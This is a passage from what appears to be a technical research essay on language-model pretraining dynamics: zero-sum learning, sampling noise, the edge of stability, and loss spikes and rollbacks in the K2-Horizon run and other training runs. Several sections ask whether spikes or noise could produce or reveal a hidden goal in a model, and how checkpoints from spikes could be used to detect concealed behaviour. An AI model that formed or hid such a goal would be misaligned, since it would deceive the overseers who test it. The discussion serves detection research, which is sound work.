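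Single examples can get worse without any oscillation. Mircea and colleagues measured this in language models, where improvements on some tokens were increasingly cancelled by worsening on others. They call this zero-sum learning, and it accounts for most of the abrupt slowdown in the training loss. If M is the average size of the changes in token loss and D measures how much they cancel, the overall loss changes by M(1 − D). Around the slowdown, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which by itself would make progress 1.5 times slower. D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which by itself would make progress ten times slower, because the part that doesn't cancel shrank from 0.5 to 0.05. Together, these changes reduced the overall improvement from 0.375 to 0.025.

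This conflict arises because the gradients of different tokens point in opposing directions, not because the updates overshoot, so a smaller learning rate can't fix it. Mircea and colleagues measured the curvature along the updates and found that it peaked before the slowdown and then fell. After the slowdown, the loss on most tokens also changed almost linearly over the length of an update, so the updates weren't overshooting a minimum for those tokens. Larger models had somewhat less cancellation after the slowdown, possibly because they have more directions in which many tokens can improve together.

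In the image classifiers, about half of all training pictures got worse at every step, mostly by small amounts, so a rise in the loss on one example is weak evidence of anything unusual. Rosenfeld and Risteski learned from the extreme cases by looking at the pictures and finding what they had in common. Mircea and colleagues measured how much the changes in token loss cancelled out but didn't examine what the worsening tokens had in common, so we can't tell from their result whether a shortcut caused any of the increases.

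## Sampling noise in language-model pretraining

A language model's loss curve fluctuates for two reasons that look the same on a plot. Each point is usually the loss on one batch, and some batches are harder to predict than others, so the curve would fluctuate even if the weights did not change. The updates are also computed from batches, so they point partly in random directions. Unlike the variation in batch difficulty, this randomness can make the model worse by raising its loss over the training data as a whole.

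### Batch loss and training loss

The first effect is small when batches are large. Suppose token losses are independent and have a standard deviation of 3. The average loss over a batch of 131,072 tokens then has a standard deviation of about 0.008. For a batch of 33.5 million tokens, the size used in the K2-Horizon run, it is about 0.0005. Tokens from the same document aren't independent, so the actual variation is larger. Researchers can remove this variation by measuring the loss on one fixed set of text before and after an update.

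Even in a network with a single weight x, a step can lower the loss on its batch while raising the training loss. Suppose the loss on each batch is ½(x − a)², where a varies between batches with mean zero and variance s². The training loss is then ½x² plus a constant. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, each step moves x a tenth of the way towards that batch's a, which always cuts the loss on that batch by 19 percent. But if a is farther from zero than x and on the same side, the step raises the training loss. Once x has settled into fluctuating around zero, half of all steps raise the training loss if a is normally distributed.

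Real networks also fit the batch used for a step much better than the rest of the data. *Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate* (2023) describes an image classifier in which a single step cut the loss on its own batch from 1.8 to 0.5, below the average of about 1 for a fully trained network of this kind. The loss on images outside the batch fell only if the step was small enough. *Empirically explaining SGD from a line search perspective* (2021) measured the training loss along the line of each of 10,000 updates to a small image classifier. The batch loss consistently sloped down more steeply than the training loss, so the updates made less progress than the batch loss suggested. The training loss along each line was close to a parabola, so a second-order approximation should describe a step well.

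### The expected change from one step

Let g be the gradient of the training loss and g + ξ the gradient of the batch loss, where the noise ξ averages to zero over batches and has covariance matrix Σ. With H for the Hessian, a step changes the training loss by approximately

−ηgᵀ(g + ξ) + ½η²(g + ξ)ᵀH(g + ξ)

Averaging over batches removes every term that contains ξ only once. The term ξᵀHξ stays, and its average is tr(HΣ), which is the curvature in each Hessian direction times the noise variance in that direction, summed over all directions. So

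expected change ≈ −η‖g‖² + (η²/2)(gᵀHg + tr(HΣ))

Without noise, this is the familiar trade-off between slope and curvature. The noise term doesn't shrink with the gradient, so near a minimum, where ‖g‖² is tiny, it dominates and the average step raises the loss. A small enough η still gives an expected improvement wherever the gradient isn't zero, because the noise term is multiplied by η² and the slope term only by η. Larger batches also reduce the noise term, since doubling the number of independent examples halves Σ.

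In the one-weight network the curvature is 1, and with η = 0.1 a step takes x to 0.9x − 0.1ξ. Each step therefore multiplies the average of x² by 0.81 and adds 0.01s². The average levels off at 0.01s²/0.19 ≈ 0.053s², which keeps the training loss about 0.026s² above its minimum however many more steps are taken at this learning rate. If η drops to 0.01, that gap shrinks to about 0.0029s² within 200 steps and eventually levels off near 0.0025s².

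### A river in a valley

A language model in pretraining is rarely stuck in this way, because it can still improve in other directions. In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) picture the loss as a valley with steep sides and a river running gently downhill along its floor. Noise bounces the weights up the sides, which raises the loss, while the weights drift downstream. The river is similar to the central flow, but here sampling noise alone is enough to keep the weights off the valley floor.

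They wanted to explain a training schedule that holds the learning rate constant for most of the run and then lowers it quickly. Under this schedule, the loss stays higher than with a gradually falling learning rate, drops sharply at the end, and often finishes lower. A made-up valley, L = 3 + ½x² − 0.1y with a noise variance of 20 in the x direction, behaves the same way:

| | Height of the floor | Average loss |
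|---|---|---|
| η = 0.1, after 200 steps | 2.80 | 3.33 |
| η = 0.01, after 200 steps | 2.98 | 3.03 |
| η = 0.1, after 1,000 steps | 2.00 | 2.53 |
| η = 0.01, after 1,000 steps | 2.90 | 2.95 |
| η = 0.1 for 1,000 steps, then 0.01 for 200 | 1.98 | 2.04 |

After 200 steps, the run with the larger learning rate looks worse even though it has moved farther along the floor. In the last row, the loss drops by 0.49 over the final 200 steps, but only 0.02 of that comes from new progress. The other 0.47 reflects earlier progress that noise had hidden.

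Wen and colleagues prove that the extra loss is proportional to the learning rate, while progress along the river depends on the sum of the learning rates so far. The proof for noisy training assumes a straight river and no noise along it. To test this picture on a real model, they trained a GPT-2 with 124 million weights at a constant learning rate and measured the loss on the straight line between its weights after 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. The loss dipped between the two checkpoints, as expected if they lie on opposite sides of a valley. They also trained a second branch from the 20-billion-token checkpoint with a falling learning rate, and the loss fell smoothly along the line from that checkpoint to the end of the branch.

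They suggest that the valley's shape comes from differences in how predictable tokens are. In their toy language, each city has its own mix of first names, and the model predicts a resident's name from the city. At the best weights, a city's total curvature is 1 minus the sum of its squared name probabilities, which is about 0.02 if 99 percent of residents share one name and 0.9 if ten names are equally common. Predictable facts therefore form the gentle river, and open-ended choices form the steep sides. The model learns the facts while the learning rate is constant and learns the probabilities of uncertain names mostly when the rate falls.

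### How often one step raises the loss

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, measured how single updates change a language model's loss on a fixed reference set. They trained models of up to 1 billion weights with Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of each matrix's update across its directions, and mostly ran it without momentum. At many points in training, they froze the model, drew several separate batches, and tested the update from each.

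The average update achieved almost nothing. In four runs of a 130-million-weight model, the net drop in loss was typically only 4 to 6 percent of what the slope alone predicted, and curvature and noise cancelled the rest. In a further run they also included the weights that a second optimizer, AdamW, handles, and the net drop was under 1 percent. The loss still fell over thousands of steps. Trying other learning rates from the same checkpoint shows how fine the balance was:

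| Learning rate tried | Average change in loss, 22 million weights | Average change in loss, 130 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.0197 | −0.0190 |
| 0.04 (the run's own rate) | −0.0003 | −0.0021 |
| 0.08 | +0.1522 | +0.1334 |

Chen and colleagues report these averages but not how often an update raised the loss. Their confidence intervals allow a rough estimate. If the changes are normally distributed, about four in ten updates would have raised the loss in the smaller model at its own learning rate, compared with about one in fifty in the larger one. Each estimate covers one checkpoint and leaves out the weights that AdamW updates, so the frequency over a whole run could be quite different.

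When they kept training the larger model at the doubled rate, the average change returned to nearly zero within 1,000 updates. After the final lowering of the learning rate, this branch had a lower validation loss than the branch kept at the original rate. So an update that makes the model worse on average can be part of a better run. Cohen and colleagues saw a similar adjustment in a small image classifier trained on batches. After a brief initial period, the expected change in loss from a step was sometimes negative but often positive, whatever the learning rate and batch size. A smaller step or a larger batch at the same weights would have consistently lowered the loss.

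The formula for plain SGD doesn't apply exactly to Muon. In the 22-million-weight model, doubling the batch size turned the average change slightly positive, to 0.004. The less noisy update followed the true gradient more closely, but the curvature along it was also higher, and Muon doesn't shorten the step when the gradient is less noisy.

### Updates restricted to the sharpest directions

If noise keeps pushing the weights up the steep sides of the valley, most of the gradient should point back down those sides and little of it along the river. Gur-Ari and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that the gradient lies mostly in the few directions of greatest curvature, and suggested that learning might happen mainly in those directions. Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested that suggestion on three small networks,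 which classified digits, photographs and the sentiment of sentences.

The researchers trained each network normally until more than 95 percent of the gradient's length lay in the sharpest directions (ten for the image tasks, two for the sentence task). From then on, they kept only the part of each update in those directions. The loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. When they instead removed that part and kept the small remainder, training went as well as before. The photograph classifier was only about 53 percent accurate at the switch, so it still had plenty of room to improve.

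Their explanation uses the loss ½(1000x² + y²). At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), so 99.9 percent of its length points along x. But x is already close to its best value, and the next noisy batch will displace it again, so lasting improvement has to come from y. When they switched a digit classifier from batches to the full data, the gradient almost immediately stopped pointing mostly along the sharpest directions. When they switched another classifier from the full data to batches, the gradient turned back toward those directions just as fast.

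The result also held for momentum and Adam, although less of their updates lay in the sharpest directions to begin with. In *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) prove that, for quadratic losses with a large enough gap between steep and shallow curvatures, there is a range of learning rates at which the loss rises in the steep directions and falls in the shallow ones. *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss* (2018) had already reported that a typical SGD step is too long to reduce the loss along the sharpest direction.

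### The edge of stability with batches

Noise also complicates the edge of stability. When networks train on batches, sharpness usually levels off below 2/η, and it does so at lower values when batches are smaller. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, propose a different measure, batch sharpness. For each batch, they measure the curvature of that batch's own loss along its own gradient, and then average over batches, with more weight on those with longer gradients:

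batch sharpness = E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²]

Here g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the batch loss. In the image classifiers tested, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there at every batch size. At 2/η, on a locally quadratic loss, the average step no longer lowers the loss even on its own batch.

An oscillating loss alone doesn't show that training has reached this edge. By the expected-change formula, the average step leaves the training loss unchanged when (gᵀHg + tr(HΣ))/‖g‖² equals 2/η. In the stalled one-weight network, x² averages about 0.053s², so this ratio equals 2/η, or 20, even though the curvature is only 1 and noise alone causes the oscillation. Andreyev and Beneventano tell the two cases apart by raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch partway through a run. If noise is the cause, the oscillation widens and settles again. If the valley is too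 steep for the steps, the loss shoots up in a catapult. In their runs, catapults followed such changes only after batch sharpness had reached 2/η.

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain why ordinary sharpness settles below 2/η. In the two-equation model of self-stabilization, the sharpness stops rising only when the average of x² equals 2α/β. Sampling noise causes some of this oscillation, so the weights can oscillate widely enough before the sharpness reaches 2/η. The sharpness settles below 2/η by ηβσ²/(4α), where σ² is the noise variance in the sharpest direction. With η = 0.01, a typical swing of 0.02 and σ² = 0.4, it would settle near 195 instead of 200, and halving the batch size would lower it to about 190. Like the original model, this one allows for only one unstable direction.

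Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* that, at the common momentum setting of 0.9, batch sharpness settles near 0.2/η for small batches and near the full-data threshold of 3.8/η for large ones. Momentum therefore lets training enter sharper regions when noise is low and pushes it into much flatter ones when noise is high. Like the two papers before it, this work tested only image classifiers.

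### Pretraining runs of up to 787 million weights

Cai and colleagues looked for the edge of stability in language models of 43 million to 787 million weights, mostly trained with AdamW on web text. Computing the exact threshold is infeasible at this size, so they estimated it by simulation. Starting from a saved checkpoint, they replaced each batch's loss with its local quadratic approximation and ran the optimizer on that for a fixed number of steps. They repeated this at several learning rates, using the same sequence of batches each time. The critical learning rate is the lowest one at which the weights diverged from the checkpoint. If it is close to the rate used in training, the model is at the edge of stability.

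Cai and colleagues first had to deal with directions in which the loss curves downward. In such a direction, the quadratic approximation falls without limit, so the simulated weights diverge at any learning rate. With a curvature of −5 and η = 0.01, for example, their distance from the curve's peak grows by 5 percent per step and is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. Real training stays stable because the actual loss doesn't keep curving downward. After the initial warm-up, the strongest downward curvature was less than a tenth of the strongest upward curvature. Cai and colleagues call this the edge of convexity, because the loss is nearly, but never completely, bowl-shaped. For the simulation, they added just enough upward curvature to cancel the downward curvature.

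They then tested more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs. At many of them the critical learning rate was close to the actual one, and in one example the simulation was stable at the training rate but diverged at 1.2 times that rate. The regime disappeared when the learning rate fell far enough, though it came back after some smaller cuts. It also disappeared in runs with small batches, where, after the early phase, the simulation was stable at every learning rate they tried. With a peak learning rate of 0.04, well above the best range, the critical rate was about a tenth of the actual one, and the final loss was higher.

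The small-batch result seems to conflict with Andreyev and Beneventano, who found batch sharpness at 2/η for small batches too, but both findings may be right because the optimizers, data and definitions all differ. For language models trained with small batches, the simulation suggests that the loss fluctuates mainly because of noise, not because the steps are too large for the curvature of the loss.

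### Barriers and concealed behaviour

Noise can in principle push weights over a loss barrier, but it is unlikely to push them over a high one. In the stalled one-weight network with normally distributed noise, the loss above the minimum is more than ten times its average on about 0.16 percent of steps, and more than thirty times its average on about four steps in 100 million. In a large model, the extra loss is spread across many directions. If noise raises the loss by 0.5, spread equally across a million directions, each direction accounts for 0.0000005, and a barrier of even 0.0001 in one of them would be practically impassable.

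Real noise is much less even, and a few steep directions may get a large share of it. But when Song and colleagues restricted updates to those directions, the weights hardly moved from where they were at the switch. In the larger GPT-2 model, the straight line from the noisy checkpoint to the end of the branch with the falling learning rate is a monotone path. Training did not need to cross a barrier on that stretch, although it covers only the last fifth of one run. This fits with the results of Xing and colleagues, who rarely saw an update cross a barrier.

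Noise can still affect which model training produces, because smaller batches lead to flatter regions of the loss. Andreyev and Beneventano could not reproduce this effect, which requires the curvature itself to vary from batch to batch, by adding random noise of similar strength to the full-data gradient. The effect is gradual, like self-stabilization, and doesn't depend on a lucky jump. It is unknown whether it makes a hidden goal more or less likely.

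Noise is also a poor way to reveal concealed behaviour. If the river-valley picture is right, it mostly disturbs the probabilities of tokens that were uncertain anyway. As with the swings of the image classifiers, the errors at different checkpoints should largely cancel. They could change an answer when the top options were nearly tied, but there is no reason for them to add up to a consistent goal. If the same odd behaviour appears in many checkpoints, averaging their weights should preserve it while removing much of the noise.

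The exception is a run of unusually sharp batches at the edge of stability, which Andreyev and Beneventano observed setting off catapults.

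## Loss spikes in the training of a 375-billion-parameter model

Sampling noise moves a language model's loss up and down within a narrow band. In large training runs, the loss also sometimes jumps far above that band, usually for a few steps and occasionally for hundreds. The most detailed public record of these loss spikes is *K2-Horizon*, which covers six language models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights. The K2 Team counted spikes both in the training that produced each finished model and in the stretches of training it discarded, which developers rarely publish.

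### How the team counted spikes

The team scored every step by comparing its loss with recent losses. The comparison uses the rolling median, which is the median loss over the last 1 percent of the run (a few thousand steps for the largest model). It also uses the typical fluctuation, which is the median distance of the losses in that window from the rolling median. The score is

z = (loss − rolling median) / (1.4826 × typical fluctuation)

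The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the losses are normally distributed. A few extreme losses hardly change a median, so one spike doesn't make the next one harder to detect. A spike starts when z goes above 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row.

This test is sensitive to small rises in loss. In one example, the loss of the largest model rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, which gave a z of about 15. One unit of z was therefore about 0.012, so a rise of 0.06 would have counted as a spike. Half of the spikes in the first phase of this model's training lasted four steps or fewer. The median spike peaked at a z of about 17, but the highest reached about 950. At 0.012 per unit, that would mean a loss of roughly 12, close to the 12.4 of a model that guesses at random among the 250,624 tokens in the vocabulary.

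A loss spike that lasts one step may simply come from an unusually hard batch, but that explanation is much less plausible for a spike that lasts many batches.

### Spikes kept and spikes discarded

The largest model trained for 210,000 steps on one mixture of data (phase 1) and then for 240,000 steps on another (phase 2). When the loss went badly wrong, the team or its software restarted training from an earlier checkpoint and discarded the steps after it. Phase 1 had 83 spikes on the path that led to the final model and 184 on discarded branches. Phase 2 had 71 and 38, respectively.

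| Model | Steps | Spikes kept | Spikes discarded | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36 billion | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
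| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

Returning to the latest checkpoint loses at most 250 steps, and the table includes only rollbacks that went back further than that. The largest model had 40 such rollbacks, 35 of them after a spike. The longest discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens of training.

Rollbacks affect both halves of the argument about hidden goals. A discarded spike can't have carried the final model across a loss barrier, because the weights it produced are gone. Rollbacks also bring the last step of the argument, that no stage along the way stands out as a failure on the training data, closer to true, but only because the team removed many of the failures. Of the 376 spikes in the largest model's pretraining, 222 are on discarded branches. The other 154 are on the path to the final model, so the loss didn't fall steadily along it.

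### Two long incidents

A spike that began at step 84,114 of phase 1 raised the loss from about 0.9 to 5.4. The loss stayed above 2 for 151 steps, during which the model processed about 5 billion tokens. The loss hadn't returned to normal when this branch ended at step 84,547. The run resumed from step 82,001 and passed through the same steps without a spike.

Another spike was harder to get past. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. That is well above the loss from random guessing, so the model must have assigned very high probability to wrong answers on at least some tokens. When training resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500, the loss spiked again at nearly the same step. Over ten restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked between steps 199,538 and 199,542.

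The pattern ended only after a rollback to step 196,000. That replay got past the trouble spot, as did four later restarts from step 199,500, but new spikes followed near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The run restarted from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times, and only a rollback to step 200,000 got it through. The team deliberately lets its software repeat restarts like this, because engineers can tell from repeated failures at one step that something is wrong with the checkpoint.

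These replays all count separately, so the 184 discarded spikes in phase 1 come from a smaller number of incidents.

Restarted runs normally see the same batches in the same order. If that was true here, the run restarted from step 196,000 trained on the same batches without a spike, so the data can't be the whole explanation. In that case, the weights or the optimizer's running averages at step 199,500 must already have made a spike likely, even though the loss was still normal.

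These restarts come close to the hardest of the four tests for exposure, which is whether a behaviour was there before the disturbance. But the team reports only the loss and probably didn't change the order of the data. Five spikes in the same place show that the model had a persistent weakness, but not whether it behaved the same way each time.

### The smaller models and K2-V2

In phase 1, the largest model was by far the least stable of the six, with 13.8 rollbacks per 100,000 steps. But size doesn't explain everything, since the 7-billion-parameter model had a rate of 3.9 and the 32-billion model only 1.2. These two models saw the same batches at every step, yet one had 509 spikes and the other 105, including the discarded ones. The 3.7-billion and 36-billion models also shared their batches, and had 226 and 33 spikes respectively. If difficult batches alone caused the spikes, models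 trained on the same batches should have had similar numbers of them.

The timing of the spikes changed from one generation of models to the next. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an earlier model from the same team, with 70 billion weights, and uses the same score. The vast majority of that model's spikes came in the first 40 percent of training. For five of the six newer models, the share was between 43 and 67 percent, closer to the 40 percent that an even spread would give. The exception is the 0.9-billion model, at 91 percent.

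The team hypothesizes that a constant learning rate makes the spikes recur. K2-V2 and the 0.9-billion-parameter model were trained with a gradually decreasing learning rate, while the other five were trained with the rate held at its peak. The hypothesis is plausible because a lower learning rate raises the stability threshold. But the 0.9-billion-parameter model is also the smallest and was trained on the least data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

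After pretraining, the largest model trained for another 57,000 steps on more carefully chosen data, mostly at a lower learning rate. Twelve spikes remain on the final path, ten of them barely above the threshold. There were still three rollbacks, about as many per step as in phase 2, but they were much shallower.

### Rollbacks elsewhere

Engineers restarted runs to get rid of spikes well before K2-Horizon. *COPUS* (2026) reports that the loss spiked roughly 20 times during the training of PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights. The PaLM team went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it. Meta's engineers lowered the learning rate before restarting the training of their language model, OPT.

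Rolling back training or skipping data may not remove the underlying problem. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that simple rollbacks stopped spikes only temporarily. DeepSeek's software now responds to a spike with a short rollback and then changes, for a while, how the model assigns tokens to its experts (sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens). *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) found that skipping the triggering batches in small models only postponed the spikes. The 375-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern after step 199,540, when each escape from one spike led to another a few hundred steps later.

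A spike can also do lasting damage if nobody reverses it. Marin, an open project that trains language models in public, had several spikes while training a model with 32 billion weights. The engineers tried limiting the gradients and updates more strictly and skipping steps with extreme values, but none of this made much difference. After a later spike, which they call "a Bad Spike", the loss didn't return to its old level. This suggests that a spike can move a large model somewhere it doesn't quickly leave. Since the model ended up worse, it isn't evidence that a spike can carry training over a barrier to a model that performs better.

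Some recent runs had few such problems. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a single isolated spike in the whole run. *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports obvious spikes, but none that required going back to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate.

These reports are hard to compare with K2-Horizon's counts, because a spike that stands out on a plot is much larger than one that just exceeds a z of 5. Many published loss curves are also smoothed. Averaging over 1,000 steps would turn K2-Horizon's one-step rise from 0.89 to 1.07 into a rise of 0.0002. The Step 3.5 Flash curve is more convincing than most because it shows every step without smoothing. If developers can nearly eliminate spikes, nobody can rely on them to reveal hidden behaviour, whatever a spike might show.

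### The chance of saving a spike

The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, so a four-step spike had about a 1.6 percent chance of coinciding with one. The team later deleted most of these checkpoints, usually keeping one per 5,000 steps, which lowered the chance that a permanent checkpoint captured such a spike to about 0.08 percent. If all 154 kept spikes had lasted four steps, two or three would have coincided with some checkpoint, and probably none with a permanent one.

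Long spikes are easier to catch in a saved checkpoint. The incident that began at step 84,114 was still going on at steps 84,250 and 84,500, when the software was due to save checkpoints. But the team's monitoring program is designed to remove long spikes. Every 30 minutes, it checks the last 35 minutes of losses for ten consecutive steps that are all above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2. If it finds them, it restarts the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble. The program ignores a four-step spike, but a spike that short will almost certainly fall between checkpoints. K2-Horizon reports no test of what the model did during any of the stretches discarded in these restarts.

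Saving an extra copy of the model whenever z exceeds 5 would solve much of this problem. The finished model's weights take up 758 gigabytes, so one copy for each of the 376 spikes would need about 285 terabytes, but the team would need copies for only a sample of the spikes. A copy saved after a spike begins would miss some one-step spikes, so advance warning would help.

The length of the gradient barely helps predict a spike. The K2 Team found that when the logarithm of this length was one standard deviation above normal over the previous ten steps, the odds of a spike rose by a factor of 1.9 in phase 1 and 1.8 in phase 2. Increases between 11 and 100 steps earlier had no measurable effect. In phase 1, spikes began on at most about one step in 800, so even if the logarithm were three standard deviations above normal, the chance of a spike at the next step would be under 1 percent. The team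 also notes that the rise in the last ten steps may already be part of the spike.

Other signals may work better. Marin's engineers noticed that unusually large updates always came before their loss spikes. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) tested this on models that learn from pictures and captions. In the largest model, 14 of 15 loss spikes came one to eight steps after a measure of update size jumped in the first layer. There were 76 such jumps, so most were false alarms, but a false alarm would only mean making an unnecessary copy.

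The loss curve itself may also help predict spikes. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) describes small transformers learning modular addition, which is arithmetic with remainders. A rule based on the roughness of the recent loss curve predicted every spike in runs that the researchers had not used to set its threshold. It is unclear whether this would work for a large language model trained on varied text.

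### What a model does during a spike

No published study appears to examine how a large language model behaves during a spike, beyond its loss and its scores on standard tests. The closest evidence comes from comparing models before and after spikes, from test scores, and from the individual predictions of a small model.

*BioMatrix* (2026), a paper on two models trained on text and biological data, compares checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike. The loss on held-out data was essentially the same, so these spikes left no obvious damage. The comparison can't show what the models did while the loss was high.

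Longer spikes can hurt performance. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), about an earlier model with 65 billion weights, distinguishes benign spikes from "malignant" ones. Benign spikes usually come with very large gradients, which the training software shortens, so the weights don't move much. Malignant spikes can last for more than 100 steps, and some of their gradients are small enough to escape shortening. The team found in its evaluations that these spikes were destructive and rolled them back. K2-V2's developers also found that wide spikes sometimes hurt performance on later tests. A drop in scores shows that abilities suffered, but not whether the model was doing something else instead. Test scores can also drop without a spike in the loss, as they did at some K2-Horizon checkpoints.

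Chen and colleagues examined individual predictions by a model with 162 million weights, which they had trained at a high learning rate to provoke spikes. At the peak of one spike, the model's worst mistake was on the word "Commandery". After "Command", it put nearly all its probability on "ible" instead of "ery". The loss on "ery" was 610, meaning the model gave the correct token a probability of about 10⁻²⁶⁵. When they replaced "Command" with a comma, the loss on "ery" fell to 12.7, an ordinary value for a continuation that makes no sense.

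A small number of such tokens produced most of the spike. Ignoring as few as 0.2 percent of tokens during training removed the major spikes, although the model then learned less well. So a high average loss doesn't have to mean the whole model has broken down. The average of 18 in the K2-Horizon run could mean that 3 percent of tokens had a loss of about 600 and the rest were normal.

To count as exposure, a spike has to show something specific, and this example doesn't. When the model predicts "Commandible", we learn that it has malfunctioned, as we would from an agent that walks into walls, but we learn nothing about what it was trying to do before. One small model can't establish what happens in a large one, but this example doesn't support the idea that a spike uncovers a coherent hidden behaviour.

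Researchers could run a better test with checkpoints that already exist. The 65-billion model had two malignant spikes, and the team let training continue through both for the benefit of researchers. According to the model card for LLM360's *K2 Loss Spike 2*, the first spike lasted for about 34 checkpoints, or about 130 billion tokens, and the second for about 8 checkpoints. For every checkpoint from a spike, the team also released the corresponding checkpoint from the normal run. LLM360's *K2 Spike 1* lists ten checkpoints from the first spike, numbered between 160 and 178. Researchers could give both versions the same prompts and look for differences that persist from one checkpoint to the next. Persistent differences would be more interesting than scattered errors, but researchers would still have to show that the tendency behind them existed before the spike. It may also be a mistake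 to look for a hidden goal at this stage, since the model has only learned to predict text and nobody has yet trained it to pursue goals.

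## Loss spikes reproduced on purpose in small language models

Researchers can provoke loss spikes in small models, usually by raising the learning rate, then repeat the run with one thing changed to see whether the spikes go away. Doing this dozens of times with a 375-billion-parameter model would be too expensive. The small-model experiments provide good evidence that spikes can be caused by a delay in how Adam adjusts its steps and by rounding error in the model's last layer. Both causes matter when judging whether a spike exposes something about the earlier model, because the spike itself may have created the behaviour seen during it.

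### Adam's steps outgrow the curvature

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average v of the squared gradient and divides the weight's step by √v. If g is the current gradient,

new v = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

where β₂ is a setting, typically between 0.95 and 0.999. If a weight's gradient stays near zero for a while, v shrinks by the factor β₂ at every step. The effective learning rate, η/√v, therefore keeps growing.

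In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show that this can cause a spike even on the parabola ½x², where the curvature is always 1. Plain gradient descent converges there at any learning rate below 2, but Adam's loss falls steadily and then spikes even at much lower rates. With Adam's usual momentum of 0.9, the weight becomes unstable once the effective learning rate passes 2 × 1.9/0.1 = 38. If the effective rate starts at 1 and the gradient is negligible, then at β₂ = 0.99 the rate grows by 0.5 percent per step and passes 38 after about 720 steps.

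In one run, the instability began at step 782. The gradient started to grow, but v kept shrinking for another 63 steps because the old average still outweighed the new gradients. By then the effective rate was more than a third above the threshold. Then v rose, the steps got shorter and the loss fell. With β₂ = 0.5 and less momentum, v kept up with the gradient, and the weight only oscillated mildly.

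A lower β₂ helps because v grows faster when the gradient returns. If a gradient is ten times as large as √v, one step multiplies v by about 1.1 at β₂ = 0.999 and by about 10.9 at β₂ = 0.9.

In a network, the curvature after Adam's rescaling can pass 2/η without the loss rising. In a small network trained with Adam, Bai and colleagues found that the largest rescaled curvature exceeded this threshold ten times, but the loss spiked only seven times. Each spike came when the curvature along the gradient had also passed the threshold.

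They then trained a Transformer with about 10 million weights on synthetic reasoning problems, with β₂ = 0.999. The loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, v for the embeddings and part of the attention layers was multiplied by 0.999003 at each step, almost exactly the 0.999 expected if new gradients contributed nothing. Random batches made single curvature measurements noisy, so they took the lowest value over three consecutive steps. This measure passed 2/η at all seven spikes and at no other time. Because it includes the step after the current one, it is more useful as evidence about the cause than as a practical warning.

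A larger model with 187 million weights, trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, also had repeated loss spikes at β₂ = 0.999, and lowering β₂ made them less frequent. But many developers of large models already use 0.95 or less and still see spikes, so a high β₂ can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues, whose small model produced the "Commandible" error, also used 0.95.

The parabola may make a β₂ of 0.95 look safer than it is. Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, mapped which Adam settings cause repeated spikes in six small models. At a momentum of 0.9, their fitted curve for a parabola puts the boundary at a β₂ of about 0.987, but for a small Transformer learning division with remainders, the boundary is about 0.73. Their explanation is that a confident model sits in a narrow, gently curved bowl with very steep walls, and a normal update can be long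 enough to hit a wall. Measuring only the curvature at the bottom would not reveal this danger. They have not fully derived the boundary for real networks.

### What the data contribute

Chen and colleagues tested whether the batch on which a spike begins is to blame for fast spikes, which rise abruptly and usually recover. Ignoring the worst 0.2 percent of tokens hid these spikes but impaired learning.

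The researchers skipped the batches that triggered the spike and restored the optimizer's state from one or two steps earlier, but the average output score soon swung sharply again and more spikes followed. The weights or the optimizer's running averages were already in a state in which another batch could set off a spike.

In *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models*, Tian and Paquette (2026) trained two language models on the same data in the same order, starting from different random weights. The ordinary ups and downs of the two loss curves matched, since both models were trained on the same easy and hard batches, but the spikes came at different steps.

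The overall structure of the data can still contribute to loss spikes. Tian and Paquette also produced spikes in a simple model with a quadratic loss, provided the learning rate was close to the value at which training diverges and a few directions in the data had much more variance than the rest. Sampling noise was enough to cause these spikes, without the changing curvature that self-stabilization requires.

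The fast spikes also depended on the model's architecture. They came from models whose normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network, had no trainable multipliers. When Chen and colleagues added the multipliers in five matched pairs of runs, the spikes largely disappeared.

### Rounding error and the last layer

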